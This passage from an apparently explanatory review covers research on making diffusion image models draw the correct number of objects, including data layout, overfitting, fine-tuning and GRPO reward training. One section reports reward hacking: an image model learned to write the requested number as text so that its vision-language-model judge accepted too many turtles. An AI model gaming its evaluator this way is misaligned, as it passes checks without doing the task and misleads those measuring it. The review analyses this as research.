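Crowding had a clearer effect. The team added objects to the colour and spatial tasks until these scenes also held up to ten. With 10,000 training pictures, this lowered accuracy on both tasks, though accuracy fell less than it had for counting. Crowding is therefore part of the problem, but counting also seems to be difficult in itself.

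Counting was worse when the objects varied in shape, size and colour than when they were identical spheres. The extra variety gives the model more to learn, which may outweigh any benefit from making the objects easier to tell apart.

Fixing the objects' positions helped most. In the grid version, the scene has ten sectors arranged in a circle, and a picture of $n$ objects always fills the first $n$ sectors. The team also tried this with more realistic 256 × 256 pixel pictures of cars on varied backgrounds, using text prompts and models of about 200 million weights. The table gives exact accuracy in per cent.

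| Training pictures | Random places | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| 100,000 | 87.2 | 99.8 |

Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the simpler layout. But the model can now fill each place without information about the others, as in the grid experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The near-perfect scores show that the models can use the requested number, and that errors begin when they have to coordinate objects in arbitrary places.

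### How counting gets worse while the loss falls

When trained on 10,000 pictures, the U-Net counted best after about 2,000 steps. By step 20,000 it was drawing too few spheres, and accuracy had collapsed first for the largest counts. The pictures still looked sharp and varied, and the training loss had fallen smoothly throughout.

This is possible because the loss doesn't measure the count. It is the squared error of the predicted noise, averaged over the whole latent, which has 16 × 16 = 256 positions for a picture of this size. If a sphere covers six positions, getting the whole sphere wrong affects about 2% of the positions in the average. The spheres also remain visible through the noise in most training steps, so the denoiser can reduce its error by learning edges and shading. It has to place the spheres itself only when it generates a new picture.

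Part of the decline is overfitting, in which a model improves on its training pictures and gets worse on new ones. On pictures held back from training, the loss rose for every dataset size except 100,000. Memorization may explain why the decline was worst for large counts. Correct pictures with fewer than five spheres were closest to particular training pictures, while those with more were further away. There are far more ways to arrange nine spheres than two, so a training set covers a much smaller share of the arrangements of nine.

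The internal vectors for the ten counts also moved closer together when the dataset was small. This doesn't seem to be the cause of the failure, although it resembles the encoding problem that Paiss and colleagues addressed in CLIP. Accuracy still collapsed when the team replaced the count encoder with a frozen one that they had already trained to separate the counts. The denoiser in these models therefore fails to use the count even when the encoding is clear.

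Anyone training a model to count should therefore check its counts during training. Jeong and colleagues did this every 500 steps and reported the best version. The final version, after 20,000 steps, would have done much worse on the 10,000 pictures.

### Three blue spheres

A model that has learned what "three" means should be able to draw three blue spheres even if it was trained only on images of three red spheres and five blue ones. To test this, Jeong and colleagues combined ten sphere colours with ten counts, arranged the 100 pairs in a 10 × 10 table, and left whole diagonals out of the training data. The first diagonal contains one red sphere, two green, three blue and so on, so removing it takes away one pair for each colour and each count. They removed 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals. With eight removed, the training images show each count in only two colours.

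The more pairs were removed from the training data, the less often the model drew the missing ones correctly. Larger datasets helped but didn't prevent the decline. Accuracy fell more on counting than on the colour task, but less than on the spatial task. With half of the pairs missing, the model was typically off by one sphere when it miscounted, so it had learned roughly what each number means, but not independently of colour.

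Accuracy levelled off, so training for longer didn't help. The grid improved the counts slightly but made the colours less accurate. Replacing the list of ten numbers with text vectors from CLIP gave noticeable gains, but accuracy still fell as more pairs were missing. This matters for real image generators because no collection of captions contains every kind of object in every number. Adding pictures of five dogs may do little to help a model draw five axolotls.

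### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with LoRA on about 1,500 images from SPEC, a dataset with more realistic scenes. They trained separate models for spatial relations and counting, and tested each on its training prompts. The training loss fell for both models. Accuracy rose on spatial relations but fell on counting, and other LoRA sizes and learning rates gave the same result.

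This resembles the dip in MOSAIC, but training on a small dataset can also improve counting. Yue and Vance fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on about 2,000 of its own pictures that showed the correct number of objects, and its accuracy improved for four and twelve objects. Those pictures were already in the model's style, so it had little to learn from them besides the count. SPEC's pictures look different from the model's, and some of its captions are odd ("an image featuring four mouse"). Training on them may have taught the model SPEC's style and made its counting worse.

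### Ten spheres and fifty rabbits

MOSAIC seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that more data didn't teach diffusion models to draw up to fifty objects. Their largest dataset and the largest balanced MOSAIC set both had 10,000 pictures for each count, so the amount of data per count can't explain the different outcomes, but almost everything else differed between the two studies.

| | Jeong and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
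|---|---|---|
| Counts | 1 to 10 | 1 to 50 |
| Training | whole denoiser, from scratch | LoRA on an existing model |
| Size of model | about 90 million weights | 2.5 to 12 billion weights |
| How the count enters | one position in a list | number word, through CLIP and T5 |
| Resolution | 128 × 128 | 512 × 512 |
| Pictures processed in training | up to 41 million | up to 640,000 |
| Test object | the same spheres | rabbits, absent from training |
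| Exact accuracy (%) | 96 | below 23 |

The range of counts explains part of the gap, since the fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev was usually right for one to nine rabbits. Training length is probably another factor, since a model in MOSAIC processed about 64 times as many pictures. The test object also made Zhao and colleagues' task harder, but their models also failed on the prompts paired with the training pictures.

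MOSAIC refutes the strongest version of their conclusion, that the architecture of diffusion models rules out exact counting, but it doesn't show that the same method would work for fifty objects. The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the count, and even ten spheres needed more than 50,000 pictures. Training a MOSAIC model on one to fifty spheres would test this with fairly little compute, but neither team did so.

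### Rewarding correct counts

Since the ordinary loss doesn't measure the count, one could train on the count directly. In reward training, the model draws pictures, a program scores them, and training makes pictures with high scores more likely. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which draws several pictures for the same prompt and compares them. If picture $i$ receives the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

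$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose the model draws four pictures for the prompt "four cats", and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two pictures more likely and the last two less likely. If all four receive the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

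With a deterministic sampler, each denoising step has only one possible outcome, so training has no probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO solves this by adding randomness at each step. Each step then has many possible outcomes with known probabilities, and training can make the ones that led to good pictures more likely.

Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall GenEval score from 63% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues then had people count the objects in the trained model's pictures for GeckoNum's simplest prompts:

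| Requested count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy (%) | 97.5 | 100 | 97.5 | 95 | 43.75 | 30 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The model did slightly better than GPT-4o at four objects, but at seven it produced the right number only once in 40 attempts, far less often than FLUX.1 [pro]. Most of its counting ability is limited to four objects or fewer, and four is also the highest number in GenEval's counting prompts. Zhao and colleagues didn't include the model without reward training, so it's unclear from the table whether that training made results for five to ten objects a little better, no different or worse. Yue and Vance found hardly any benefit above ten.

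The best current models also have little room left to improve on GenEval's counting task. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists counting scores of 72% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 79% for FLUX.1-dev and 89% for Qwen-Image, or 93% for Qwen-Image when a language model improves the prompts. Some of the remaining errors are probably the detector's, as the audit by Mun and colleagues suggests. A reward based on the same detector would train a model to avoid correct pictures that the detector marks as wrong.

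### What an imperfect counter teaches

Reward training can also teach an image model to exploit a counter's mistakes. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an image model trained on prompts for a certain number of animals, with rewards from a vision-language model. The image model learned to write the requested number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the garbled words "sixx ttutttas", and the vision-language model accepted it as six turtles because of the text.

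However, an inaccurate counter can still be useful. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) applied GRPO to a model that fills in masked parts of a picture, with CLIP providing the reward. CLIP counts poorly, but the image model's counting still improved. The paper attributes this to GRPO using only differences in reward within a group, so CLIP just has to score better pictures higher than worse ones. In a check with ten prompts, CLIP did give higher scores to prompts that stated the correct number.

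The explanation is plausible for errors that affect every picture in a group equally. If a counter always misses one cat in five, a picture with more cats still gets a higher count. But the explanation doesn't cover the turtle case, where the error raised the scores of only some pictures, because training favours the pictures with raised scores.

### ABACUS: a counter inside the model

*ABACUS* (Mondal, Nag and Dutta, 2026) uses a counter that is part of the image generator. It starts from UniLIP-3B, a model with one branch that answers questions about pictures and a diffusion-based branch that draws them. Such models can often count four apples in a picture but fail to draw four.

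The team first improved the counting branch with two million labelled pictures. It divides a crowded picture into quarters, and divides those again if necessary, so that it only has to count a few objects at a time. On the photographs of FSC-147, a standard counting test, its average error fell from 30.2 objects to 5.7. The team then froze this branch and trained the drawing branch, first on captioned pictures and then with GRPO. For each prompt, the drawing branch makes eight pictures. If the prompt asks for $c$ objects and the counting branch finds $\hat c$, the reward is

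$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{|\hat c - c|}{c}\right) + 0.1\,a$$

where $a$ is a score for the picture's looks from another model. For six requested objects, the first term is 1 if the count is right, 0.85 if it is off by one and 0.72 if it is off by two. A near miss therefore earns more than a bad miss, which helps when none of the eight pictures is exactly right.

When many objects are requested, the reward only weakly favors the exact number. With 30 requested objects, being off by one lowers the reward by only 0.03. If $a$ ranges from 0 to 1, an image with 29 objects earns a higher reward than a correct one when its aesthetic score is more than about 0.33 higher.

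The table gives exact accuracy in per cent. The first column is based on the detector YOLOv9 and the others on people's counts.

| Model | CoCoCount, detector | CoCoCount | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLIP-3B | 34 | 39 | 30 | 40 |
| CountGen | 50 | 54 | 48 | 44 |
| ABACUS | 71 | 77 | 65 | 95 |

ABACUS roughly doubled the accuracy of the model it started from. The same training raised the accuracy of BAGEL, a larger model, from 36% to 76% on CoCoCount, as measured by the detector. The comparison with CountGen is less exact because its human-rated scores probably come from an earlier study with different raters. Those scores, on CoCoCount and T2I-CompBench, are identical to the ones its team published in 2024.

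Ordinary training on captioned pictures gave 45% on CoCoCount. Adding GRPO with a separate counter raised this to 62%, and using the model's own counting branch instead raised it to 71%. Mondal and colleagues credit the last nine points to the two branches adapting to each other. That explanation can't be quite right, because the counting branch stays frozen while the drawing branch learns. A simpler explanation is that the counting branch is more accurate than the separate counter.

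When one model does both tasks, its branches may share errors. If the counting branch counts two overlapping cats as one, it rewards the drawing branch for adding another cat and can't detect the mistake afterwards. Some weak evidence suggests that the counting branch influences what the drawing branch produces. The counting branch relies on visible object centres, and Mondal and colleagues note that the drawing branch came to favour pictures in which the centres are visible, even when objects overlap. Here the tendency is useful because it also makes the objects easier for people to count.

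Picking the best of several pictures may reveal the problem more directly. When the counting branch chose among eight pictures, exact accuracy was 80%. If this figure is also for CoCoCount, that is surprisingly little improvement over the 71% for a single picture. Either some prompts nearly always fail or the counter often picks a wrong picture, and the same is true of the 45 attempts per prompt in the D2D study.

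People who counted the objects accepted more of ABACUS's final pictures than YOLOv9 did, so the drawing branch hasn't merely learned to make pictures that its own counter miscounts, as the turtle model did. Mondal and colleagues don't report how people's counts compare with the counting branch's counts of the same pictures. That comparison would show how many errors the two branches share.
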